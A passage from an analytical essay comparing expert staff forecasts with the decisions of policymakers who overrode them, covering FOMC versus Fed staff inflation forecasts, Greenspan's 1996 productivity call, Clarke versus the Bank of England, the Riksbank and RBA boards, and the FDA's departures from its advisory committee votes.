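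They re-estimated the equation with a method meant to correct for this, and the weights on inflation became 4.77 for the staff and −3.64 for the FOMC. These are implausible weights for combining two forecasts, and their standard errors are above 2, so the correction mainly shows how little can be learned from the data when the two forecasts are this close. For unemployment and growth, neither forecast had a weight clearly different from zero. They also replaced the FOMC's actual forecasts with versions predicted from the staff's forecasts and past data. The staff still did better on inflation, and the results for the other two variables remained inconclusive.

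Franses and his co-authors also tested whether the FOMC has expertise of its own, and concluded that it does. They found that earlier forecasts and recent economic data help to predict the committee's forecast for all three variables, even once the staff's forecast is known. But this shows only that members depart from the staff in a systematic way. A member who always added half a point to the staff's inflation forecast after a bad year would pass the test even if this made the forecast worse.

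They also reject the Romers' equation for interest rates because, they argue, it follows from the forecasting equation only under implausible assumptions. This objection seems to misread the Romers' shocks as surprises in inflation, unemployment or growth. The Romers' series measures unusual changes in interest rates, so there is no reason one equation should follow from the other.

They judged the two groups "equally good or equally bad" overall. This is fair for unemployment and growth, but too generous to the FOMC on inflation, the variable central banks care about most. Their own comparison shows a median squared error for inflation of 0.19 for the staff and 0.28 for the FOMC.

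### Were the members trying to forecast?

Ellison and Sargent (2009), in *A defence of the FOMC*, accept the Romers' numbers but think the FOMC's forecasts have a different purpose from the staff's. In their account, the staff use the best available model to predict what will happen. The committee suspects that this model is wrong somewhere and wants a policy that will work tolerably well even if it is. So it works out what would happen if the model were wrong in the most damaging way, chooses a policy to cope with that outcome, and publishes this worst case as its forecast.

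Formally, this is a game in which the policymaker chooses the best policy they can while an imaginary opponent distorts the model to do as much harm as possible. The opponent is penalized for larger distortions, and the penalty is higher the more the policymaker trusts the model. With a high penalty, the worst case stays close to the staff's forecast. If the penalty is too low, the opponent can do unlimited harm and the problem has no solution, which the paper calls "neurotic breakdown".

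Ellison and Sargent then simulated an artificial economy run in this way for 68 periods and applied the Romers' equation to it. The weights on inflation were 1.22 for the staff and −0.16 for the committee, and the weights on unemployment were 1.02 and −0.15, all very similar to the real ones. The committee's forecasts had larger errors, and gaps between the two sets of forecasts predicted policy shocks, even though the simulated committee was doing exactly what a cautious committee should do.

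The FOMC's actual forecasts don't obviously look like worst cases, since on average they were higher than the staff's for inflation but lower for unemployment. According to the paper, low unemployment and high inflation together can be a sign of worse trouble later. Its model reproduces this pattern of forecasts if the committee largely trusts the staff's account of how the economy moves but doubts their estimate of its current state.

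If this is right, the Romers mistook a disagreement about caution for a disagreement about facts, and the accuracy of the FOMC's forecasts doesn't show whether it was right to depart from the staff's. Vincent Reinhart, a former senior official on the Fed's staff, made a related point when the Romers presented their paper, saying that the members "can be bad forecasters and good policymakers".

But the simulation shows only that worst-case forecasts could produce the Romers' results, not that FOMC members were publishing worst cases. There are several reasons to doubt that they were. Under the Fed's present system, each member gives the "most likely" path of the economy, according to the Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025), though the instructions may have been looser in the 1980s. In 1991 Greenspan seemed to believe that inflation would be lower, and he gave reasons.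 And in the Ellison and Sargent model, the committee's forecast is the staff's forecast with a distortion added, so it can never contain extra information. The model therefore can't explain why the FOMC's growth forecasts were so useful after 1991.

### Leaning toward outside opinion

A simpler explanation is that members paid attention to other people's forecasts. Nunes, in *Do Central Banks' Forecasts Take Into Account Public Opinion and Views?*, compared the FOMC's forecasts with those of the White House and a survey of private forecasters. When the outside forecast was higher than the staff's, the FOMC's usually was too. For each variable and each outside source, this rule correctly predicted whether the FOMC would be above or below the staff in at least three cases out of four.

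For inflation, the committee moved about a quarter of the way from the staff's forecast toward the outside one. It moved about 40% of the way for unemployment, and a little more than a quarter for growth when the outside forecast was the White House's. Nunes also calculated how far it should have moved to make its errors as small as possible. For inflation, and for the White House's forecasts of unemployment and growth, it should have stayed with the staff's forecast or even moved slightly away from the outside one. It should have moved about 12% of the way toward the private unemployment forecasts, but it moved 39%. Only the private growth forecasts should have had more influence, with a move of about 42% instead of 25%.

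The averages help to explain why the committee did worse on inflation than on anything else. In the comparison with the White House, inflation averaged 3.9%. The staff had forecast 4.2%, the FOMC 4.3% and the White House 4.4%, so the committee's shift toward the White House took it further from the outcome. On unemployment and growth, the staff had been too pessimistic and the White House was more optimistic, so moving toward the White House brought the committee's average forecast closer to the outcome.

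Nunes does not claim that the White House or anyone else influenced the FOMC. The outside forecasts were complete before the staff's, so outsiders were probably not copying the committee, but members and outsiders may have thought alike. He also says the extra weight may be justified, because forecasters who did well in the past may not do so in future, and many experts recommend giving similar weight to every serious forecast. His results count somewhat against the worst-case explanation, although he treats the two as compatible. The FOMC's forecasts differ from the staff's in the same direction as those of private forecasters, who do not set interest rates and have no reason to publish worst cases.

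In this kind of override, policymakers prefer common opinion to the staff's view and add no private insight. That is a reasonable strategy unless the staff are much better forecasters than everyone else, as they seem to have been on inflation in the 1980s and 1990s.

### Better in bad times

The Romers' sample ended in 2001 because the Fed had not yet released later Greenbooks. Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that policymakers had improved on the staff's forecasts in more recent years, and did so more when economic conditions were unfavourable or uncertain. That seems plausible to me, since staff models rely on past relationships that are most likely to break down in a crisis, while Reserve Bank presidents talk regularly to businesses that may notice trouble before it appears in the statistics.

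Filippou, Mitchell and Nguyen (2023), in *Do Policymakers Add Value in Their Tales?*, reached a similar result from the words used at the meetings. They used software to measure how optimistic each text was, and how much attention it gave to particular risks, in almost forty years of FOMC transcripts and staff documents. The members' discussion helped to predict unusually good or bad outcomes, especially for growth and unemployment, even after allowing for the staff's documents. With a broader set of measures, it helped with inflation too. The members speak about a week after the staff finish writing, so some of their advantage may come from more recent news.

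The staff's and policymakers' forecasts tracked each other very closely. Brookings' *The Fed staff forecast vs. the median FOMC forecast* compared 142 pairs of forecasts from 2007 to 2017. For growth in the following year, the average gap was 0.21 percentage points. The two groups were almost equally accurate, and their errors were highly correlated. This is compatible with Binder and Wetzel's result, because a forecast can add information without being more accurate on its own.

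Even so, the committee's median forecast for overall inflation was higher than the staff's in 75% of the 142 pairs and lower in only two. In December 2015, when the Fed raised rates after holding them near zero for seven years, members expected inflation of 1.6% in 2016 and the staff expected 1.2%. Actual inflation was 1.7%. These higher forecasts are hard to read as worst cases, since for much of that decade the Fed's problem was inflation below its 2% target, and a higher forecast was the more reassuring one.

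### The inflation surge of 2021 and 2022

After the pandemic, inflation rose faster than it had for forty years. In *Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff's Inflation Forecast Errors since 2019*, Peneva, Rudd and Villar (2025) describe what the Board's staff predicted and when. All three work on that staff, and they presented the analysis to the FOMC. The table compares the staff's forecasts with the committee's median forecasts, which the Chicago Fed study collected. Both are forecasts of core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next.

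| Forecast | For 2021 | For 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| FOMC, December 2020 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Staff, March 2021 | 2.2% | about 2% |
| Staff, October 2021 | 4.0% | |
| FOMC, December 2021 | | 2.7% |
| Staff, January 2022 | | 2.8% |
| Staff, March 2022 | | 3.8% |
| First published outcome | 4.5% | 4.7% |

The forecasts come from different months, so the table can't show which group was slightly better. But around the turn of 2022 both expected inflation of a little under 3% for the year, and both were wrong by about two points. There is no sign here that the committee was overruling staff who had seen the surge coming. The two groups agreed but were still wrong, because they shared an understanding of the economy that did not fit the new conditions.

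The inflation surge is also hard to reconcile with Ellison and Sargent's theory, in which the committee publishes worst-case forecasts to guard against errors in the staff's model. The staff's model was wrong in 2021. Even when Peneva and colleagues gave it the actual figures for unemployment, energy prices and import prices, it predicted only a small part of the rise in inflation, mainly because it left out factors such as shortages of parts and workers and measured the tightness of the labour market poorly. A committee publishing its worst case in December 2021 should have forecast inflation well above 2.7%.

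The staff warned that inflation might exceed their forecast, and by July 2021 they judged the risks to be mostly on that side, but their warnings were too mild. In March 2021 they described a scenario with much stronger price pressures, in which overall inflation reached 2.4% by the end of 2022. The actual figure was 6%. They forecast the later fall in inflation more accurately. In July 2022 they predicted that overall inflation would fall by 4.9 points by the end of 2024 while unemployment rose by only 0.8 points. Inflation fell by about 4.5 points and unemployment rose by 0.5.

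The Chicago Fed study compares the FOMC with private forecasters over a longer period. Before the pandemic, the committee's forecasts of core inflation for the following year were off by an average of 0.28 percentage points. The average error rose to 1.39 points for forecasts made between mid-2020 and the end of 2023. In that later period, the average error was 1.46 points for a survey of the large dealers that trade with the Fed and 1.54 points for the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The FOMC's errors may have been slightly smaller because it forecasts a few weeks after these groups.

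After the pandemic began, households forecast consumer price inflation a year ahead more accurately than professionals did. People who answered the University of Michigan's survey were wrong by 2.18 percentage points on average, compared with 2.57 for the economists in the Blue Chip survey of financial firms. Before the pandemic, households had been much less accurate than the economists, with an average error of 1.22 points against 0.70. Households tend to overestimate inflation, which would help them in any surge, but they still did better after the study corrected for this. Their expectations began to rise as soon as the pandemic started, while the professionals' fell.

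The household surveys and the FOMC's forecasts cover different periods, so the study compares them only indirectly, by measuring each against professional forecasters. An official who trusted the public over the economists would have been right in 2021 but wrong for most of the preceding decade. The study does not show how to tell in advance which group will be more accurate.

### How good the staff's inflation forecasts are now

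The Romers' advice to take the staff's forecast as given depended on the staff being unusually good at forecasting. In May 2026 the Dallas Fed published a test of whether they still are, Chudik and Martínez García's *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*. It compares 318 staff forecasts of consumer price inflation over the next four quarters, made from July 1980 to December 2019, with the Blue Chip consensus of private economists from the same month.

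Over the whole period, the mean squared error was 1.63 for the staff and 1.58 for the private consensus. The staff were more accurate in the early part of the sample, as the Romers had found, but the private forecasts were generally more accurate from the early 2000s. The staff also did worse when inflation came in well above the forecast. In data from before the pandemic, the worst 5% of these misses were at least 2.17 points for the staff and 1.60 for the private forecasters. When inflation came in below the forecast, the staff did somewhat better at some points in the range.

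Chudik and Martínez García found that a simple average of the staff's and private inflation forecasts had a mean squared error of 1.54, lower than either alone. Nunes had found that private inflation forecasts deserved no weight beside the staff's, but his comparison ended in 1999 and used surveys that were often a couple of months old. Over the longer period that Chudik and Martínez García studied, an FOMC member who moved halfway from the staff's inflation forecast to the private consensus would have been slightly more accurate than one who accepted the staff's number. They did not test the FOMC's own forecasts, so their study can't show whether members who departed from the staff's forecasts improved on them.

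## Interest-rate decisions taken against official advice

An average over all the meetings in the Federal Reserve's forecast record can hide the few at which a powerful person rejected the official view and got their way, because most meetings were uneventful. Transcripts, minutes or memoirs from several central banks record such decisions in enough detail to check who predicted what. In the best-known case, in 1996, Alan Greenspan persuaded the FOMC not to raise interest rates although the staff expected inflation to pick up.

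### Greenspan and the productivity figures, 1996

Laurence Meyer attended his first FOMC meeting as a governor in July 1996. Mike Prell, who was in charge of the staff's forecast, reported that the economy had grown at a rate of about 3% in the first half of the year but could sustain only 2%. Meyer recalls in *Inside the FOMC* that he had wondered whether the Greenbook, the staff's forecast, was really the chairman's own. He stopped wondering when he heard Greenspan disagree with it about both inflation and productivity.

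The staff believed inflation would start to rise if unemployment stayed below a threshold somewhere between 5.5% and 6%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026). By August unemployment was 5.1%. In September the staff forecast somewhat higher inflation than in recent years, because employers were already raising pay faster and Congress had increased the minimum wage.

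Greenspan had suspected for years that workers were producing more per hour than the official statistics showed, which would let companies raise pay without raising prices. In December 1995 he told the committee that the productivity data "are lousy" and that nobody would know for five to ten years whether he was right (recounted from the transcripts in Anderson and Kliesen 2011, *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?*). In 1996 he asked two staff economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, to break the figures down by sector. They found that measured productivity in unincorporated service businesses had been falling by about half a percent a year for two decades, which few people found believable.

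This finding doesn't fully support Greenspan's conclusion. If the statistics had understated productivity growth by the same amount since the 1970s, there would be no reason for inflation to behave differently in 1996. He also needed evidence that productivity growth had recently sped up, and his best evidence was profits. Pay was rising faster and companies were not raising prices much, yet their profit margins were healthy, which is hard to explain unless each hour of work was producing more.

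The committee voted 11–1 in September to leave rates at 5.25%. The dissenter, Gary Stern of the Minneapolis Fed, argued that long periods of very low unemployment had eventually led to higher inflation. Not all the other members had accepted Greenspan's theory. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1996), members generally agreed that inflation was more likely to rise than to fall, and a few called the decision a close one. Many wanted to wait partly because they expected any rise in inflation to be small and gradual, which is a good reason to hold rates steady even if the staff's forecast is right.

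Later recollections make the opposition sound larger. In *Remembering Greenspan*, Yellen (2026) writes that much of the committee and much of the Board's staff were convinced inflation was about to accelerate and rates had to rise. Yellen, then a governor, voted with Greenspan, though she says she had trouble following his argument at first.

Inflation did not accelerate, and core inflation drifted down through 1996 and 1997 while unemployment fell to 4.7%. The staff had relied on early estimates that showed productivity growth slowing from 3.4% in the year to the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4% a year later. Revised estimates showed it rising from 1.6% to 2.5% over the same period.

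This is strong evidence that Greenspan was right about productivity, but weaker evidence that he was the better judge of inflation. Neither side stated a probability, but if the staff thought there was a 65% chance that core inflation would rise over the next year and Greenspan thought 35%, its fall would favour his view by a little under 2 to 1.

Other factors also helped Greenspan. The staff estimated that changes in how the government calculated consumer prices lowered measured inflation by about 0.2 percentage points in 1996. Employee benefit costs grew slowly, and by 1998 the staff also credited cheap imports with restraining prices. Greenspan's own second explanation was that workers feared losing their jobs to new technology and so did not press for higher pay.

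Even without a theory about computers, FOMC members could have doubted the staff's forecast. In a separate study of the 1994–95 rate rises, Kliesen found that the Greenbook had overpredicted inflation slightly but systematically. At the November 1996 meeting, Robert Parry of the San Francisco Fed reported that his bank's standard equations had overpredicted inflation by a wide margin, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Federal Open Market Committee Meeting* (1996). He lowered his 1997 inflation forecast to just under 3%, but still thought inflation was more likely to exceed that figure than fall short of it.

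The longer record is mixed. In March 1993 Greenspan told the committee that productivity was picking up substantially and that he suspected the change was "basically real". Most economists now date the acceleration to about two years later. Early in 1999 he urged members to accept his inflation forecast over the staff's, which showed inflation rising, and the committee delayed raising rates. Consumer price inflation then rose from 1–2% to 3–4% by early 2000, although oil prices caused part of the increase.

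The staff slowly raised their estimate of trend productivity growth, from 1% in 1992 to 1.5% in May 1998 and 2.25% a year later. Meyer found that last figure "too aggressive for my taste". Private forecasters were even slower, and did not raise their estimates from about 1.5% to 2.5% until 2000. Greenspan was ahead of nearly everybody in 1996, so the case is little evidence that the Fed's staff were unusually poor forecasters.

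The decision also mattered less than its reputation suggests, because in practice Greenspan had delayed a small increase by some months. The committee raised rates by a quarter of a point in March 1997. It did not cut them as inflation fell, so the interest rate after inflation reached about 3% that year, close to its peak in the 1994–95 campaign against inflation.

AI has revived a similar argument. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, has suggested that AI could let the economy grow faster without more inflation. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, reported in November that many of Warsh's colleagues blamed data-centre construction for faster price rises and were signalling support for higher interest rates. This is a disagreement between policymakers. The Fed's staff have begun to work through scenarios for AI's effects, but there is no public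 evidence that Warsh has rejected their forecasts.

### Clarke and George, 1995

Until May 1997 the British finance minister, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, set interest rates. The governor of the Bank of England advised him at a monthly meeting, and from 1994 the Treasury published the minutes some weeks later. Kenneth Clarke, Chancellor from 1993 to 1997, was a barrister and career politician. The first published minutes showed that he had cut rates in February 1994 against the advice of the governor, Eddie George, who thought a cut "would run a risk of higher inflation and some loss of credibility", according to The Independent's *Bank wins victory for openness*.

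These cases are strictly overrides, because the minutes recorded a definite recommendation from the governor. Clarke raised the base rate to 6.75% in February 1995. In May, George asked for another increase, and Clarke refused. Clarke told the House of Commons that they agreed entirely on the object of policy, so they supposedly differed over what inflation would do. Another member said that governments are "judged right or wrong by the events as they unfold" (Hansard, 1995).

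In August the Bank forecast that underlying inflation was "more likely than not" to exceed the Chancellor's 2.5% limit in 1997 if the base rate stayed at 6.75%. According to The Independent's *Clarke to hold firm on interest rates*, this implied that George had just advised an increase for the fourth time in a row. The newspaper saw a threat to the government's plans for tax cuts, and an election was due by 1997.

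Clarke did have some expert support. The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain Grapples With Raising Interest Rates* reported that, according to Treasury sources, he was impressed by an analysis from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which predicted that inflation would remain moderate. Private economists were divided. He therefore seems to have been choosing between two sets of experts more than following a hunch against expert advice, though he had an obvious reason to prefer the forecast that allowed lower rates.

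Journalists soon judged that Clarke had been right. Figures published in August 1995 showed that headline inflation had stayed at 3.5% in July, when forecasters had expected a sharp rise. The Independent's *Inflation fears unfounded* concluded that he had made the right decision "whatever his motives". A later editorial in the paper, *No big gestures please, Ken*, held that he had been right "against the odds" and that George had lost credibility by being both ignored and wrong.

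These verdicts came much too early. The same editorial noted that interest-rate decisions take about two years to have their full effect, and the Bank's prediction was for 1997. Headline inflation was also a poor test because it included mortgage interest payments, so a rate rise in May would have pushed up the July figure, whatever its later effect on inflation.

On the official figures, underlying inflation, which excludes mortgage interest, averaged about 2.8% in 1997. The Bank had correctly said that it would probably be above 2.5%, but its forecast assumed a base rate of 6.75%, and Clarke had cut the rate four times by June 1996, to 5.75%. George opposed the last of these cuts, according to The Independent's *Governor opposed Chancellor's interest rate cut*. If the rate had stayed at 6.75%, inflation would probably have been somewhat lower and might have met the limit. Neither man had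 forecast the sharp rise in the pound from the second half of 1996, which held inflation down by making imports cheaper.

The evidence does not show that Clarke judged inflation better than the Bank. The worst outcome George warned of did not happen, but underlying inflation ended a few tenths of a point above the limit. A Chancellor who cared a little more about growth than the governor did could reasonably have accepted that. Clarke never presented the decision in those terms, perhaps because admitting that he would tolerate a small overshoot would have weakened confidence in his own limit.

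### Svensson and the Riksbank majority, 2010–13

Lars Svensson, who had proposed that policymakers should take the staff's forecast as given, was a deputy governor of the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, from 2007 to 2013. He and Karolina Ekholm were often in the minority when the bank's six-member executive board voted on interest rates.

Between the summer of 2010 and July 2011 the majority raised the Riksbank's rate from 0.25% to 2%. Svensson argued that the bank's own forecasts did not justify the rises, because they showed inflation below the 2% target and unemployment higher than necessary. The Fed had a similar outlook and was loosening policy. According to The Money Illusion's *Hawks try to rewrite history*, Per Jansson, another deputy governor, later defended the rises by pointing out that the economy was growing at about 6%, inflation was around 2% and household credit was growing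 at about 9%. These figures describe the economy at the time, whereas Svensson's objection was based on the bank's forecasts.

The staff's own position is hard to recover because the Riksbank's published forecast represents the view of the board's majority, which could change the forecast as well as the interest rate. Outsiders therefore can't measure the gap between the staff's forecast and the policymakers' the way they can at the Fed.

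The Swedish parliament commissioned *Review of the Riksbank's Monetary Policy 2010-2015* (2015) from the American economist Marvin Goodfriend and the former Bank of England governor Mervyn King. They criticised the decisions made after 2011 but not the earlier ones. According to Svensson, they found that the majority had kept policy too tight after 2011 because it worried about household debt, and had deliberately used over-optimistic inflation forecasts to justify a higher rate.

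Svensson accepted that half of the verdict, but in *Response to Goodfriend and King's review of Riksbank monetary policy 2010-2015* he rejects the reviewers' conclusion that the information available in 2010 and 2011 justified the earlier increases. He also denies that he and Ekholm had broadly accepted those increases. The reviewers had inferred this from the pair's votes for only moderately lower rates at each meeting. In *Two serious mistakes in the Goodfriend and King review*, he complains that the reviewers avoided any thorough evaluation of the 2010–11 increases.

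Inflation fell close to zero in 2013 and 2014, and the Riksbank cut its rate below zero in February 2015. This supports Svensson's view of where inflation was heading, but bad luck could explain part of the low inflation. The euro area's debt crisis worsened in the second half of 2011, just after the last rate increase, and reduced demand for Swedish exports. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the years after that, when inflation repeatedly fell short of forecasts that it would return to the target.

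The majority's worry about debt was partly a matter of values. A board might reasonably accept inflation of 1% for some years to reduce the chance of a housing crash. Sweden did not have such a crash in those years, but this is hardly evidence against the majority, which presumably thought a crash unlikely but very damaging. If the majority had published an inflation forecast of 1% and explained why it would accept that, Svensson could have argued with its priorities. Instead it published an optimistic forecast, which made the disagreement one about facts, and the forecast turned out to be wrong.

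Svensson's estimate of the damage is more doubtful than his criticism of the forecasts. He calculated that below-target inflation left an average of 38,000 more people unemployed each year from 1997 to 2011. Andersson and Jonung (2014), in *The Return of the Original Phillips curve?*, call this figure misleading. They reject the assumption it depends on, that people continued to expect 2% inflation however often the Riksbank missed its target.

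### The Australian board that could not challenge its governor

The Riksbank's dissenter was outvoted even though he was one of the world's leading experts on inflation targeting. The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) had a different difficulty. Its board consisted of the governor, the deputy governor, the head of the Treasury and six part-time outsiders, most of them from business. The governor brought each meeting a recommendation that drew on the staff's analysis.

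The RBA Review (2023), an independent panel appointed by the government, gathered hundreds of interviews and submissions and more than 1,000 survey responses. It suggested that the board's outside members were not equipped to debate or challenge the governor, according to The Daily Aus' *More experts, more debate*. It also criticised "groupthink" inside the bank, where many staff said they were afraid to question their superiors. The board could therefore agree with the governor's recommendation without hearing any doubts held by the staff who had prepared the analysis.

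The Reserve Bank of Australia's board and its advisers agreed for a long period, so there is no single override to examine, and the results were not good. Inflation was below the bank's 2–3% target for most of the second half of the 2010s. In 2021 the bank said it did not expect to raise rates until 2024, but it raised them in May 2022.

More expertise might not have prevented the second mistake, since the FOMC had plenty of economists in 2021 and made much the same error as its staff. The earlier failure seems to support the panel's view better, because the shortfall lasted for years and anyone on the board could see it in the published figures. A member who felt able to ask why the forecasts kept erring in the same direction might have made a difference.

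The panel recommended separating the bank's management from its interest-rate decisions and giving those decisions to a board of specialists. Longer meetings would let members hear from a wider range of staff and consult an expert advisory group. Investor Daily reported that briefings would set out alternative policies with their costs and risks. Such briefings would be closer to the Fed's practice and would make it easier for members to disagree without having to invent a rival policy during the meeting.

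The RBA's new Monetary Policy Board took over in March 2025. The *Progress Report on the Review of the Reserve Bank of Australia* lists several changes, including fewer but longer meetings, more contact between board members and staff, and continuing work on the forecasts. In July 2025 the board voted 6–3 to hold rates, and the RBA published the count but not the names. Outsiders can now see that members disagree, but they can't yet check whether any particular member's judgement is better than the staff's.

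## How often the FDA departs from its advisory committees

Anyone can compare the FDA's decisions with the votes of its outside advisory committees, because the law requires the committees to meet in public and the agency publishes minutes that record each vote. Researchers have done this for hundreds of votes since 2008, but they know much less about whether the advice was good.

### Who votes, and on what

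The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The two that review opioids each have 11 core voting members, including one who represents consumers. A drug industry representative may sit with them but can't vote. Members serve for up to four years. The FDA usually chooses them from public nominations, but the health secretary or the FDA commissioner can also appoint members directly and remove them.

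The FDA can add temporary members to a committee for a single meeting, such as specialists in the disease under discussion. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that half of the 1,315 voters at 88 drug meetings were temporary. The FDA's later action matched the majority of temporary members at 77 meetings and the majority of permanent members at 71, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But at 18 of the 88 meetings, the action matched the majority of only one group, so the choice of temporary members can probably change the result of a close vote.

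FDA staff check committee members for financial conflicts of interest before each meeting. GAO found that the agency still had not published guidance on how it does this, which the law required more than 13 years ago. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that in July 2026 staff raised concerns inside the agency about conflicts of interest before a panel met to discuss peptides (short chains of amino acids). *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reported that the panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantial evidence that they were safe or beneficial. If the FDA rejected advice like this, researchers would count it as the agency overruling its experts.

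The FDA division reviewing a drug usually decides whether to call an advisory committee meeting, and may call one when the safety data or the company's evidence raises questions, according to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*. If the FDA approves a new drug without consulting a committee, it must explain why in writing, the consumer group Public Citizen notes in *Outrage of the Month*.

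Daval and colleagues found that the wording of the FDA's questions varied substantially. Sometimes the agency asked whether the evidence supported approval, and sometimes whether a drug's benefits outweighed its risks. For the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, it asked whether approval should "be delayed" until the results of a trial came in. A member who thought the drug probably worked could still vote to wait if they believed the FDA should require more evidence. The FDA approved both drugs before the trials had finished.

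The FDA makes the final decision and may have information that the public, and sometimes the panel, does not. When it approved selinexor in 2019, it relied partly on confidential early data from the unfinished trial, according to MedCity News.

Officials disagree about whether panels should vote. Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, wanted more meetings but fewer votes, because "people get all worked up about the voting and the voting doesn't matter", according to AgencyIQ. He thought the agency mainly needed to hear the reasons behind the votes. Peter Stein, who directed the FDA's Office of New Drugs, replied that a vote makes members give those reasons. Richard Pazdur, the head of its cancer centre, added that companies tend to hear what they want to hear from the review team and that a vote is more final, according to RAPS, an association for people who work in drug and device regulation.

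### Was the agency stricter or more lenient than its panels?

Daval and colleagues collected the minutes of all 409 meetings of the FDA's committees on human drugs from 2010 to 2021. The committee did not vote on any regulatory action at 82 of these meetings. After excluding tied votes, votes that a later vote replaced and a few unclear cases, the researchers had 298 votes. By November 2022, the FDA had acted in line with 262 of them, or 88%. The rate was about the same for new drugs, new uses of existing drugs and safety measures. It was lower for votes on whether to withdraw an accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence. The agency followed six of those eight votes.

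Favourable votes predicted the outcome much better than unfavourable ones. The FDA had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that panels supported, and 20 of the 60 that they opposed. Among the approved drugs, the median time from vote to approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one.

These figures suggest that the FDA is more lenient than its panels, but an earlier study found the opposite. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, including some on medical devices, and found that the FDA departed from the panel's recommendation 22% of the time. The agency was stricter than the panel in 75% of these disagreements. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports the counts as 62 stricter decisions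 and 21 more lenient ones.

Most of the contradiction comes from how long the researchers waited. Zhang and her co-authors looked for an FDA action within a year of the vote. Of the 48 new products that the agency had turned down in that time against a panel's advice, 29 later won approval. Daval and his co-authors counted their new-drug votes both ways, and the direction of the disagreements reverses between the two counts:

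| New drugs, 2010–2021 | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a favourable vote | 127 of 149 | 142 of 147 |
| Approved after an unfavourable vote | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 | 5 |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was more lenient | 8 | 20 |

After one year the FDA had been the stricter side in 22 of 30 disagreements, or 73%, almost exactly what Zhang found. By November 2022 it was the more lenient side in 20 of 25. The totals in the second column are smaller because Daval and his co-authors dropped the first vote on eight drugs that went back to a panel.

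The two studies also cover different years. Almost half of the stricter decisions in Zhang's study came in 2008 and 2009, before Daval's data begin, and fewer than 10% came in 2014 and 2015, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*.

Even the 75% figure exaggerates how strict the agency was, because panels vote yes much more often than no, which gives the FDA more chances to be stricter than to be more lenient. The FDA was stricter after 23% of favourable recommendations and more lenient after 19% of unfavourable ones, according to MedCity News, so the difference is small.

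When the FDA refuses a drug after a favourable vote, the refusal is often not final. A panel has to answer on the day, but the FDA can ask the company for more information or another trial before deciding. BioWorld (2019) reports that Zhang and her co-authors gave this as a reason for the agency's apparent caution. The FDA's ability to wait may also explain how it responded to safety votes. Panels voted on 27 safety measures, such as new warnings or withdrawals, and in 12 cases the FDA was more lenient because it had not acted on the recommendation within a year. The agency was slower than its panels both to let drugs onto the market and to restrict them, so "cautious" in the sense of protecting patients doesn't describe it well. Daval and his co-authors, who allowed more time and looked at partly different years, found that the FDA had followed 23 of 26 safety votes.

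Only some of these cases are rejections of the advice. If a panel votes no in 2012 and the FDA approves the drug in 2015 after a new trial, they may never have disagreed about the same evidence. At least 12 of the 20 approvals after an unfavourable vote came more than a year later. The eight that came within a year are closer to real disagreements, and they followed 12% of unfavourable votes.

Even then, it is hard to tell what the disagreement was about, because the FDA doesn't usually explain why it approved a drug that a panel opposed (Craven 2022, *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, citing an earlier study by Daval). The 2021 approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, was an exception, as its published review has a section responding to the panel's objections.

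Ayon Verduzco and Yeboah (2020), in *Disagreements Between FDA and its Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee (ODAC)*, examined why the FDA and the panel disagreed in six cancer cases. When the FDA was more lenient than the panel, it stressed that the drug worked in a new way and gave patients another option, or that the agency had approved similar drugs before. When it was stricter, it pointed to the trial's design, whether the trial measured something that mattered to patients, and whether the data were reliable. These few cases suggest that the agency's lenient decisions had more to do with the threshold for approval and its strict ones with the quality of the evidence.

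The FDA was also more likely to depart from a split panel. This makes sense if the agency treats the vote as information, since in an 8–5 vote against its position, five experts still shared its view.

### Drugs that went back for a second vote

Eight of the new drugs in Daval's data went before a panel twice. For six of them, the first panel voted against approval and the second voted for it. The other two won both votes. The FDA approved all eight after the second vote.

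New evidence is probably the main reason for the six reversals, because a company has little to gain from returning with the same data. The second panel may also have had different members or a different question, and the FDA presumably brings a drug back when it thinks the case has improved. The second vote was not necessarily better. One of the six drugs, the weight-loss drug lorcaserin, came off the American market in 2020 after a long trial found more cancers among people taking it.

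These reversals make it more likely that the late approvals were not really overrides. None of the panels that voted again repeated an unfavourable vote. The FDA usually did not go back to its advisers before a late approval, so most of the panels never saw the new data. If it had done so for the other 20 drugs, some of those panels would probably have changed their minds as well.

### Fewer meetings

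The FDA held 50 drug advisory committee meetings in 2012, the most in any year that Daval and his co-authors studied, but only 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. Meetings with a vote on a new drug fell from 26 in 2012 to 8 in 2021. According to Craven, a committee had reviewed 59% of the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2011, but only 6% of those it approved in 2021.

The FDA may be asking its committees for advice less often because meetings take time and money, and because the pandemic disrupted them, though the agency soon moved them online. Daval and his co-authors also suggest that it may be relying more on its own reviewers. They found no trend in how often the FDA agreed with the advice it received.

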